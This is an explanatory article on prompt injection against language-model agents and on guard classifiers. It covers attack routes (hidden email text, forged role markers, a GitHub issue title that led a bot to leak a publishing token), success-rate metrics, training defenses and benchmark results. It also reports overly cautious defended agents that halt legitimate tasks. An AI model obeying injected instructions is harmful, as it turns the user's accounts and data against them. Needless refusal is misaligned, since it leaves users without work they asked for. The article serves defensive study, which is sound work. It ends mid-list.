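# Prompt injection and the use of input and output classifiers to protect language-model agents

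## Prompt injection, agents and guard classifiers

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. An attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model carries them out as if they came from its user. The model may then give a wrong or slanted answer or, if it can send mail or run commands, use the user's accounts and credentials to do something the user never asked for.

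Developers defend against prompt injection by training models to ignore injected instructions and by limiting what the surrounding software lets a model do. Many also use guard classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that take no part in the task. They check what the main model is about to read, has written or is about to do, and usually return a score for how likely it is to be part of an attack.

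### The context window and the agent loop

A language model takes in text, called its context window, and produces a continuation. In a chatbot, the window holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. This text and the model's training are its only sources of information about its situation.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it has finished a task. The model itself only writes text. An ordinary program around it, which developers often call a harness, does the acting. Take a user who asks an agent to go through the morning's email and draft replies to any meeting requests:

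1. The harness places the user's request in the context window, along with a description of the tools on offer.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to act. In this case it asks for the unread messages.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the tool result, the text of the messages, to the context window.
4. The model reads the longer window and writes either another tool call or its final answer.

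Steps 2 to 4 repeat, sometimes hundreds of times in a long task. Tool results eventually make up most of the context window, and the user wrote none of them and has probably not looked at them.

### An email that gives orders

Suppose one of the messages looks like a vendor inquiry but also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger's address. This example is nearly the same as one in Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, where the instruction is in white text, so the user could open the email and still not see it. The harness fetches the message and adds it to the context window with the rest. If the model treats the instruction as genuine, its next tool call forwards the mail, and the harness runs that call like any other. The drafts may still turn out fine, and the user may never notice that the mail was forwarded.

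Defenders can stop this at several points. An input classifier screens the email after the harness has fetched it and before the agent acts on it. If the classifier's score is high, the harness can drop the message, remove the suspicious passage or warn the model. Anthropic uses roughly this method to scan all untrusted content that enters Claude's context window, and adjusts the model's behavior when a classifier detects an attack.

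The model itself may also detect that the injected instruction is not part of its task and continue drafting. Anthropic trains for this with reinforcement learning, showing the model injections inside simulated web pages and rewarding it for refusing to follow them.

If both of those fail, an action classifier can still check the proposed forwarding call before the harness runs it. Replying to meeting requests doesn't require sending the mailbox to an unknown address, so a classifier that can see both the request and the call has a good chance of detecting the mismatch. An output classifier, which evaluates the text a model produces, would help little here, but it would matter more if the injected instructions were to paste private information into one of the drafts.

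Input and action classifiers use different evidence. An input classifier examines the attacker's text, but depending on the set-up it may not have access to the user's request, and legitimate email is also full of instructions ("please send me the contract by Friday"). An action classifier judges a specific action, but that action may be routine for an email assistant, such as forwarding mail.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

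The programmer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French but instead followed instructions in the text to write something else. Goodside then tried warning the model in advance that the text might contain tricks, but this made no difference. Willison borrowed the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's input into a command and the database runs it as part of that command.

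Goodside's examples are direct injections, in which the person using the application enters hostile text that overrides the developer's instructions. Within days, people were doing the same to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot and got it to recite its own instructions. Such attacks embarrass the developer and can do worse, but the attacker is mostly attacking a service through its normal user input.

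Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker puts instructions in content the agent reads, and never needs access to the conversation. Some of the delivery routes they list are passive, such as planting text on a page and waiting for a search to retrieve it. Others are active, such as emailing the victim. They tested the attack on real products and on their own test applications, and found that text on a web page, invisible to the reader, could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. In these attacks the victim is the user, who has only asked for help with a page or an inbox. One poisoned page can also reach everyone whose agent visits it.

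A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model produce content its developer forbids, such as instructions for building a weapon. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) treats direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, though usage varies. The two overlap when a user overrides an application's instructions to get forbidden material. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish from jailbreaking because the user is the target rather than the attacker.

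A guard classifier for jailbreaks can look for dangerous subject matter, but a prompt injection may contain none. "Forward these messages to this address" would be a reasonable request in most emails. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and a classifier given only the sentence can't determine either.

### What makes an injection costly

The email agent is vulnerable to data theft because it combines private data, content from strangers and a way to send data out. Greshake and colleagues raised concerns about this combination in 2023, when they described personal assistants that read emails, have access to personal data and can send emails. The theft in the example fails if any one part is missing. An agent that reads only the user's own notes never receives the stranger's instructions, one with an empty mailbox has nothing worth forwarding, and one that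 can't contact outsiders can't send them the data. Developers can enforce such limits through permissions, but this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

Besides stealing data, injections can spread like a computer worm. Greshake and colleagues describe how an email assistant that can both read and send messages can pass a hostile one on. An assistant that only writes summaries can still mislead its reader. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed in October 2026. Each email contained an ordinary phishing lure for the human and a hidden instruction for the AI assistant, which could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. The harm occurs when the human acts on that summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

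### Attacks outside the laboratory

The clearest incident of 2026 involved Cline, a coding agent that developers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. OSV's vulnerability database entry *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports that on February 17 somebody used a compromised publishing token to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a separate AI agent with full access to the machine it runs on.

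The attacker had obtained the token through a prompt injection. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying an account from the grith.ai blog, reports that the instruction was in the title of an issue, a public report on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI bot that sorted incoming issues read the title and carried out the instruction. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was taken down. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to the same title and adds that the researcher Adnan Khan had published the weakness eight days earlier, after getting no response to a private report. Like the email agent, the bot could receive text from strangers and expose a valuable secret by acting on it.

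The mailbox case also has a real counterpart in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways an email could make Copilot leak data without a click from the recipient. Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers know of no affected customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

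Prompt injections can come from suppliers that users have chosen and pay, which are among the most trusted sources of tool results, as well as from criminals and obscure websites. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) covers a case from the same week, in which the Chinese cloud provider's official command-line tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. The messages asked agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's public internet address and the agents' own operating instructions, among other things. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer return such messages as prompts. There is no sign that any agent complied.

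The frequency of such attacks is harder to establish. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for known injection phrases. A language model then classified the suspicious passages, and staff reviewed the results by hand. Most of the injections they found were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, notes to guide AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the attacks in it were mostly crude. The archive leaves out most social media and also private email, where an attacker with a particular victim in mind would go. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people are experimenting on the open web, but weak evidence about targeted attacks. By August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026)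 was reporting that criminals had begun developing tools for such attacks.

### How testers count successes and errors

The main measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The same test can yield very different rates depending on how testers count. Suppose they make 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios like the email one, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across four scenarios. The rate is 2% if they count attempts, but 40% if they count scenarios with at least one success.

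- **Per attempt**, the rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- **Per scenario**, it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded: 4 out of 10, or 40%.
- **Within k attempts**, it is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once in the first k tries. If only one scenario fell in the first ten tries, the rate within 10 attempts is 10%. Within 100 attempts it is 40%, the same as the per-scenario rate, because 100 was the whole budget.

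If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2% and *k* at 100, that is about 87%, far above the 40% in the example. Real attempts are not independent, because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios, while the same trick works repeatedly in others. The formula is a rough guide at best, but it shows why a low success rate per attempt should not reassure anyone whose attacker can keep trying.

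Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since superseded, against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. It calculated the rate as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, a 1% rate could mean that attacks succeeded in one environment out of a hundred, or that one attack succeeded in every environment. Anthropic says that 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

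Test results also depend on the choice of attacks. A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks written without reference to the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defense behaves, as Anthropic's test attacker did. A low attack success rate on a static benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a defense will withstand adaptive attacks.

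Guard classifiers also make errors. Suppose an input classifier examines 10,000 harmless emails and 200 that contain injections. It flags 50 of the harmless emails, so its false positive rate is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. It lets through 20 of the emails with injections, so its false negative rate, or miss rate, is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

Both figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags an item. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold was 0.8, lowering it to 0.5 in the same classifier might cut the misses from 20 to 8 (a miss rate of 4%) but raise the false alarms from 50 to 300 (a false positive rate of 3%). A classifier that flagged every email would have a miss rate of zero, so either error rate means little without the other.

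A miss rate also differs from an attack success rate, because the 20 injections that got past the classifier succeed only if the model follows them and any later action classifier allows the resulting tool call.

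## Why language models obey instructions hidden in their inputs

The harness that runs an email agent can separate the user's words from a stranger's because it fetched the stranger's email itself. The model receives this distinction only in a weaker form, as part of the text it reads, and has to infer from that text whose instructions to follow. It learns to do this in training and usually does it well, but nothing guarantees that it will.

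### One sequence of tokens

At each step of a task, the harness and the model do roughly the following:

1. The harness writes out the context window as one long document, from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the latest tool result. It puts a marker at the start of each part to show its role, such as "user" or "tool".
2. A program called a tokenizer cuts the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The markers become tokens too.
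3. The model takes in the whole sequence and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next.
4. The harness picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until there is a complete tool call or answer.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as a probability distribution in *PIPETTE*. The model samples its next action *a*ₜ from π(*a*ₜ | *s*, *u*, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁…*o*ₜ₋₁). Here *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's task, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁ are the earlier actions and *o*₁…*o*ₜ₋₁ are the tool results. All of these inputs enter the same calculation. An injection in one tool result remains among the inputs at every later step, so an instruction that had no effect at step 5 may still have one at step 6.

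The markers are the clearest sign of who wrote what, and an attacker can try to forge them. Developers usually reserve special tokens for the markers and set the tokenizer never to produce those tokens from ordinary text, so a marker typed into an email is split into ordinary tokens. This prevents exact forgery, but text that resembles a change of speaker can still sway the model, and one published attack, ChatInject, imitates the formatting in this way. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which people attacked 13 models. When they reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model, fake syntax and delimiters were among the three most successful types, at around 30%.

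Even a genuine "user" marker has no built-in effect. To a model that has never been trained on conversations, it is just another number in the input. Developers then train the model on many examples in which the assistant does what the text after the marker asks, and the model learns to do the same. This behavior has to generalize for the model to handle requests that weren't in its training examples, but it can also generalize too far, so that the model follows a request inside an email.

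### Why databases could fix this and language models can't

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a database attack, and people who know that attack tend to expect a similar fix. SQL injection is possible when, for example, a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname and a carelessly written program pastes whatever they type straight into the database command.

A parameterized query prevents this attack. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses the command before it receives any surname. It then compares whatever text fills the placeholder with the surnames on file. Because the database has already parsed the command, that text cannot change it.

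In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous because no such cure exists for language models. A database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction, but a language model uses both in the same way, to predict the next token. Training, warnings and detectors try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be.

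A parameterized query for an email agent would need a slot for text that the model can read and use but that can't influence what it does next. Yet users give an agent their email so that the email will influence what it does. A meeting request should lead to a reply, and a changed date should lead to a different reply. The text of an email has no short list of permitted uses, unlike a surname in a database, which has only one.

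David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. He also recalls that SQL injection led to a decade of breaches before safe defaults spread, and fears the same will happen with prompt injection.

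This argument gives good reason to doubt any product that promises to stop prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail. A model can learn to treat tool results very differently from user messages even though its architecture doesn't require it to. The failure rates reported below vary by more than a factor of ten between models that all share this architectural flaw.

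### Agents need some of the instructions they find

Much of the work that people give agents consists of following instructions in tool results, so a model trained never to follow them could not do that work. Someone who asks a coding agent to get a project running expects it to follow the directions in the README, a file that comes with most software, and someone who asks it to fix a ticket expects it to act on the ticket. The bot in the Cline incident could not have sorted issues without reading their titles.

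*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when training goes too far in this direction. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The change requires a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model fetches the code and changes the password, but a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues found failures of this kind with two different training methods. They suspect the cause is that the training examples constantly penalize the model for following bad instructions in tool results and seldom reward it for following good ones.

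A better rule would be to follow instructions in data only when they serve the user's request, but this is much harder to apply because an attacker can choose an action that looks like part of the job. Dziemian and colleagues built their competition around such cases. In one, an agent triages a user's email, and the injection tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Email agents routinely mark messages as read. The instruction is harmful only because the user would want to know about the deadline, and the user never told the agent that.

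Refusing the whole task doesn't solve the problem either. A model can decline a jailbreak outright because the request is harmful. But if an agent drafting email replies stops when it finds an injection, it protects the mailbox and leaves the replies unwritten, and anyone who can email the user can halt it. Researchers therefore report two measures alongside the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes when an injection is present. A defense that makes an agent overly cautious will score well on attack success and badly on the other two.

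### Training a model to resist

The easiest defenses to add change only the wording around the untrusted text. Spotlighting marks the text as data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after it. Dhouib and colleagues tried both with Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time against the undefended model, 34.1% with sandwiching and 43.9% with spotlighting. David C cites a more favorable result for marking from Microsoft, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the test. Both methods rely on the model having already learned to respect the marking, which training can teach more directly.

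**The instruction hierarchy** (2024), from Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes training a model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over tool results. This gives the role markers a clear meaning, which ordinary instruction training leaves vague. The ranking helps most when instructions openly conflict, for instance when the user asks for a translation and the text contains an instruction to do something else. If the injection only adds a step to the task, the model still has to judge whether the step belongs there.

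**StruQ and SecAlign** now serve mostly as points of comparison. In StruQ (2024), developers put an injection into the data and use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the answer it would have given without the injection. SecAlign (2025) trains the model on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injection, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. As He and colleagues point out, both methods relied on injections made from templates or by hand, which are less varied than real attacks. The competition included a Meta model trained with SecAlign, and the open-weight models, including this one, were generally easier to attack than Claude and GPT.

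**Reinforcement learning on simulated injections** lets the model act and then scores the result. Anthropic's training on simulated web pages works this way. He et al. use the reward *r* = *U* × (1 − *A*), where *U* is 1 if the agent finished the user's task, *A* is 1 if it carried out the attacker's, and each is otherwise 0. The model gets feedback on its own mistakes, which supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers can't provide. But a single score for a whole episode is crude feedback, because an agent that ignored the injection but gave up one step too early scores 0, the same as one that obeyed the injection and forwarded the user's mailbox.

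**Self-distillation** makes the feedback finer. In RAISED, which Dhouib and colleagues published in October 2026, a frozen copy of the model teaches a trainable copy in two stages:

1. The frozen copy invents small tool-use tasks, many of which can only be completed by following legitimate guidance in a tool result. It solves them, and then, in a separate role, writes injections for some of the tool results.
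2. The trainable copy reads the same task, sometimes with an injection added. At every token it learns to match the probabilities that the frozen copy gave when it read the clean version.

The second stage minimizes the sum of *D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ) over all token positions *i*. Here *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution for the next token, *p*ᵢ is the trainable copy's, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. An injection doesn't change the target, so the model learns to continue as if the injection weren't there. It doesn't learn to distrust the rest of the tool result, because the frozen copy used it.

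With Gemma on AgentDojo, RAISED cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%, while benign utility fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, reduced the attack success rate to 1.1% but lowered utility by seven points. The utility gap between the two methods was wider on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which third-party content may contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow. Gemma completed 61.7% of clean tasks there before training, 60.0% after RAISED and 45.6% after SecAlign++. In a controlled comparison on ordinary questions, the self-distilled model and the original had the same most likely next token 99.3% of the time.

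These results are good, but all the attacks were static, and most of the damage in this field comes from attackers who adapt their attacks. The method also aims to restore the original model's behavior, so it preserves that model's mistakes.

**Architectural separation** changes what the model receives. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the instruction-priority embeddings of Wu and colleagues (2025), that vector also encodes the priority of the text the token came from. Every token in an email then has a priority label that the attacker can't alter by writing something in the email. This is closer to a parameterized query than anything else described here, but the model still has to learn from examples what the label should mean, and it may learn imperfectly. Piet and colleagues (2024) went further and built single-task models that never learn to follow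 instructions. An injection can't exploit instruction-following in these models, but a general-purpose agent needs that ability.

### A larger collection of attacks, a weaker agent

Training a model to resist injections takes more examples than people can write by hand. Developers therefore train a second model to attack the first, keep every injection that works, and train the first model on those injections. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a case where a better attacker did not produce a better defense.

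He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of each model on each tool's injections, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on 40 new tasks with three attacks that were in neither training set. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

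| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

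PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of four cases. He et al. attribute this to mode collapse. An attack tool is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, the reward does little to push it toward others. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers noticed that it could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick learns to resist that trick but may remain vulnerable to others.

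To test this, He and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks by strategy and then grade, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far accounted for unseen attacks. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two rounds. Their own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for a working attack that earlier strategies don't explain, and its score reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

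The explanation is more convincing than the headline result. On Llama the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those two rows are almost no evidence of whether more attacks help or hurt. The Qwen rows conflict. The one large gap is 19 tasks against 11, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment also compares two different tools rather than a large and a small collection from the same tool. It does show that the number of successful attacks, which vendors like to quote, is a poor measure of how well a developer has trained an agent.

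The same experiment shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to protect Llama best, with attacks succeeding 15% to 20% of the time, but it also cut the share of clean tasks that Llama completed from 40.21% to about 16%, and an agent that rarely completes any task is hard to hijack. PIPETTE's training method adds token-by-token feedback similar to RAISED's and has the agent check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that the resulting Qwen agent completed slightly more clean tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%. Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model.

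### How often current models follow injections

Most of the evidence on commercial models comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack competitions with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 of which succeeded. Its 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use, where the agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply, which is often all the user reads.

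Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models. The results are worse when counted by scenario, with attackers succeeding against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results and against Gemini in all 37. The attackers had help that real attackers usually lack, including being able to see the whole conversation up to the injection.

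The competition also supports the idea of a common cause. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on the weak Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. If each model had its own unrelated flaws, an attack that got past the most resistant one would have no particular advantage against the others.

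Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark grew out of these competitions. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, uses a version with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The testers selected these attacks because they worked on several models. The main measure is the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

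| Model | July 2026, within 15 attempts | September 2026, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

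In September, most of the other developers' models fell between 24% and 53%. In November, Anthropic released the successor to the leading model in the table (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The columns measure different things. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between them, probably because the attacks had changed, and the testing conditions also differed. In July, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the testers reached other companies' models through public endpoints that may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would make the other models look better than they are, so they can't explain Claude's lead. In September, the Claude models had no protection specific to prompt injection, but classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests were running and passed some requests to older Claude models. About 23% of Fable 5.1's runs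 were passed to an older model. This made little difference to the results, since attacks succeeded about 0.07% of the time when Fable 5.1 answered and 0.06% when an older model did.

The choice of models also affects the comparison. People in a competition tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models do worse on a benchmark made from the results. Anthropic marked the July figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable for this reason, and in September it left out the models that recent competitions had targeted. Anthropic is still publishing a comparison that its own models win, though Gray Swan built the benchmark and ran the September tests.

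Successful attacks also cluster in certain scenarios. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the measured figure is 20.0%. Sol evidently resists nearly every attack in some scenarios and is fairly easy to break in others, so an attacker who happens on a weak scenario will succeed much more often than average.

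This benchmark is static, but Gray Swan also has an automated adaptive attacker, Shade. For the September system card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version on 40 coding scenarios and then tested it on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. Opus 5 had looked nearly safe in July, but in this test, without the probes that Anthropic normally runs to detect injections, 90.93% of the attempts against it succeeded. Sonnet 5 held up best, at 19.47%, though Shade still broke it in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, and real attackers rarely get to practice on the exact task they will attack.

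Fable 5.1's attack success rate in that test was 56.87%, but all of the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, the older model that took over when the cybersecurity classifier flagged a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because those requests were not a random sample. The classifier had already diverted about 64% of the traffic, which may well have included the most aggressive attacks.

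### More capable models are not reliably safer

More capable models do not seem to be much better at resisting prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates of 13 models with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and, with so few models, could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than ability.

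Within the Claude family, the larger models did do better in the competition, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The 2026 models break that pattern. In Anthropic's July test of agents that use a web browser, again without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, from the company's most capable line, and 0.93% of the time against the cheaper Sonnet 5. The order reversed when the same two models operated a computer screen, with Mythos 5 at 0.82% and Sonnet 5 at 2.25%, so a model's record in one kind of work does not reliably predict its record in another.

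Letting a model reason at length before it acts also has uneven effects. In the July tests, extended thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but in the browser the rate was 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without it.

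## Classifiers that screen what the agent reads

Because even the most resistant models follow some injections, many developers add an input classifier. It may be a list of suspicious phrases, a small neural network, a second language model or a formula applied to the agent's internal state. These designs differ widely in speed and in the attacks they can detect, but the harness uses them in much the same way.

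### From tool result to flag

Suppose the email with the hidden instruction sits in the middle of a 1,300-token thread, and the developer screens tool results with Prompt Guard 2, an openly available classifier from Meta.

1. The harness fetches the thread and holds it back from the agent.
2. The harness splits the text, because Prompt Guard 2 can take in only 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends scanning the segments in parallel. This thread makes three, of 512, 512 and 276 tokens.
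3. The classifier scores each segment between 0 and 1. Say the scores are 0.01, 0.93 and 0.02.
4. The harness compares the highest score with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the second segment is enough to flag the thread.
5. The harness responds, for example by deleting the thread or attaching a warning to it.

Using the highest score keeps a short injection from being averaged out by the harmless text in a long document. The average of these three scores is 0.32, well under the threshold. But every extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm, so the harness will wrongly flag long documents more often than short ones. A split can also fall in the middle of an injection and leave two fragments that each look harmless. Overlapping the segments makes this less likely but requires more scanning.

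Prompt Guard 2 receives only the segment, without the user's request or any indication that the text came from an email.

### What a false alarm costs

Deleting the whole result is the safest response to a correct flag. But if the flag is wrong, the agent never sees the thread and may confidently tell the user that nobody asked for a meeting this morning. Deletion also creates a new kind of attack, because anyone who can comment on a web page could keep the agent from seeing the whole page by posting text that triggers the classifier.

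Cutting out only the suspect passage keeps the rest of the text, but the harness first has to find the passage. Scoring each segment narrows the search to 512 tokens, which is still several paragraphs. A wrong cut can be harder to notice than the removal of the whole text, because what remains may seem complete. The agent may also need the sentences most likely to resemble an injection. In the password example from Dhouib and colleagues, the agent would be stuck if a filter cut the sentence about the verification code.

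When the classifier triggers a warning, the agent gets the full text plus a note that it may contain an attack. A false alarm then does little more than make the agent unnecessarily cautious. But a real injection still enters the context window, and whether it succeeds depends on the model the classifier was supposed to protect.

Stopping to ask the user works if the user is there and can judge the answer. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and that after enough of them people stop looking closely at what they are approving. Those prompts concern routine actions, so a rare alert about a suspicious email might get more attention, though each false alarm would reduce it.

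A harness can also pass uncertain cases to a slower and more capable classifier. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tried this with three fast classifiers and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. They reached an overall miss rate of 1% only when more than 91.8% of the inputs went to GPT-5.5, so the fast classifier saved almost no work. The test was extreme because 88% of its inputs were attacks. The researchers had also chosen the reviewer's threshold to avoid misses, and at that threshold it flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts in the tuning data, so sending it a case was close to blocking the case.

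### Pattern rules

The simplest input classifiers are lists of patterns, usually regular expressions, that match wording common in attacks. They run almost instantly and need no training, and an engineer can see which rule matched.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested such rules from prompt-shield, an open-source detector that Munirathinam develops. The rules ran on their own against 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks that were not used in writing the rules, and detected 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three sets. Attack type explains most of the spread. The rules detected about 92% of attacks that openly tell the model to drop its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections, which contain none of the usual override words.

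More rules won't close that gap, since a polite request can be worded in any way. Munirathinam instead uses sequence alignment, a method biologists use to compare strands of DNA. The detector scores how closely a text matches a known attack, allowing for synonyms and inserted words. On a public dataset from the company Deepset, this raised the F1 score from 0.033 to 0.378. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks and recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. The looser matching also raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless texts chosen for their attack-like vocabulary.

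### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. Prompt Guard 2, the detector from the security company ProtectAI and an academic model called PIGuard are all versions of DeBERTa, a family of small encoders from Microsoft, that their developers fine-tuned on labeled examples. A segment of text goes through such a classifier as follows:

1. The tokenizer cuts the segment into tokens and puts a special classification token in front.
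2. The encoder turns each token into a vector and revises the vectors layer by layer, using information from the tokens on both sides. The classification token's final vector serves as a summary of the segment.
3. A last layer multiplies that vector by learned weights to produce two numbers called logits, one for "benign" and one for "malicious".
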